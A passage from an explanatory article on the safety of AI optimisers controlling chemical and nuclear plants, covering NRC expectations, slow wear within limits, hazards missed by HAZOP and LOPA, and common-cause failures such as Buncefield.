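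Nuclear regulators face a similar choice, but their fallback is more difficult. A chemical reactor is often safe once its feed has stopped and it has cooled down. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6 or 7% of its full power, so its safety systems must also keep cooling it.

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of the gaps in its rules on AI. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC expects models based on physics, not learned ones, in roles that matter for safety. The NRC's concerns include opacity, rare inputs, conditions that differ from the training data, and the lack of an independent way to know the right answer in a test. *GURU* adds that the NRC's proposed 2026 rule for microreactors (very small nuclear reactors) anticipates autonomous operation.

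Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds AI systems with a separate rules engine and physics model, so they have an interest in finding that regulators want this design. They write in their abstract that guidance "now requires" it, but later acknowledge that their sources, which include a gap assessment and a proposed rule, don't form one certification regime. An operator should therefore plan for a separate, physics-based safety case, but shouldn't assume that having one will get an AI controller approved.

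### What the layers miss

A shutdown system acts when a measurement crosses a limit, so it doesn't prevent slow damage within the limits. For example, a reactor's optimiser might raise the feed temperature to save energy. The temperature stays below the alarm limit, but the feed pipe corrodes faster. If the pipe has 4 mm of metal to spare and loses 0.2 mm a year, it will last 20 years, and an inspection after ten years is early enough. If the hotter feed increases the loss to 0.5 mm a year, the pipe will fail after eight years, before the inspection. The relief valve won't prevent this, because the pipe breaks at normal pressure.

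Engineers can set limits on cumulative exposure, such as the number of hours a year above a certain temperature, and include the cost of wear in the optimiser's objective. They should also base inspection dates on how the optimiser runs the plant. Operators may have avoided a hotter feed for years out of habit, in which case no written limit would cover it.

The layers can also fail to protect against hazards that the original analysis missed. That analysis is usually a HAZOP study, in which a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen with more flow, less flow, a higher temperature and so on. An optimiser may find a combination of small deviations that the team never discussed. For example, it might run the reactor slightly too cool while keeping the feed high. The feed then reacts more slowly than it arrives, so it builds up in the reactor. When the temperature rises again,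 the accumulated feed reacts all at once. The shutdown function closes the feed valve at 11 bar, but the accumulated feed is already in the reactor, and the relief valve may be too small for such a fast reaction.

No LOPA would have shown this, because engineers calculate the risk only of accidents they have listed. Meeting the industry's codes isn't enough either. In 2010, six workers died at the Kleen Energy power plant in Connecticut when natural gas used to blow debris out of pipes exploded. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the relevant codes did not address how to clean such pipes safely.

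Plants already review equipment modifications before making them. They should do the same before giving an optimiser another valve, a wider range or a new objective, even if the equipment stays the same. The review can start with the actions available to the optimiser. For the reactor's two valves, engineers could simulate all 77 combinations from the earlier example, each from several starting temperatures and amounts of unreacted feed, and look for combinations that let feed build up.

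The third weakness is that one cause can disable several layers. The LOPA multiplied 1 in 100 for the shutdown function by 1 in 100 for the relief valve to get a 1 in 10,000 probability that both fail. Suppose a sticky by-product blocks both the pressure sensor's connection and the relief valve in 1 of every 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail is then about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the LOPA's figure. Even before the optimiser was installed, this would have raised the frequency of the accident to 1.1 per 100,000 years, just above the target.

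In December 2005, several layers of protection failed at once at a fuel depot at Buncefield in England. A tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. The control room's alarms used the same gauge, so they didn't sound. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report published afterwards, has appendices on tank overflow and automatic overfill protection.

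An optimiser can also create a common cause of failure by running several units in the same way. Suppose the relief valves on five reactors send gas to one flare, which can safely burn the gas from only two reactors at a time. When operators ran each reactor differently, a brief loss of cooling water might have pushed one of them over its limit. If one optimiser holds all five at 10.4 bar, the same loss may open all five relief valves together. Each reactor's LOPA would still look acceptable, because it gives full credit to that reactor's own relief valve. Engineers would have to analyse the shared flare separately, and either enlarge it or cap the number of reactors the optimiser may run near their limits at once.
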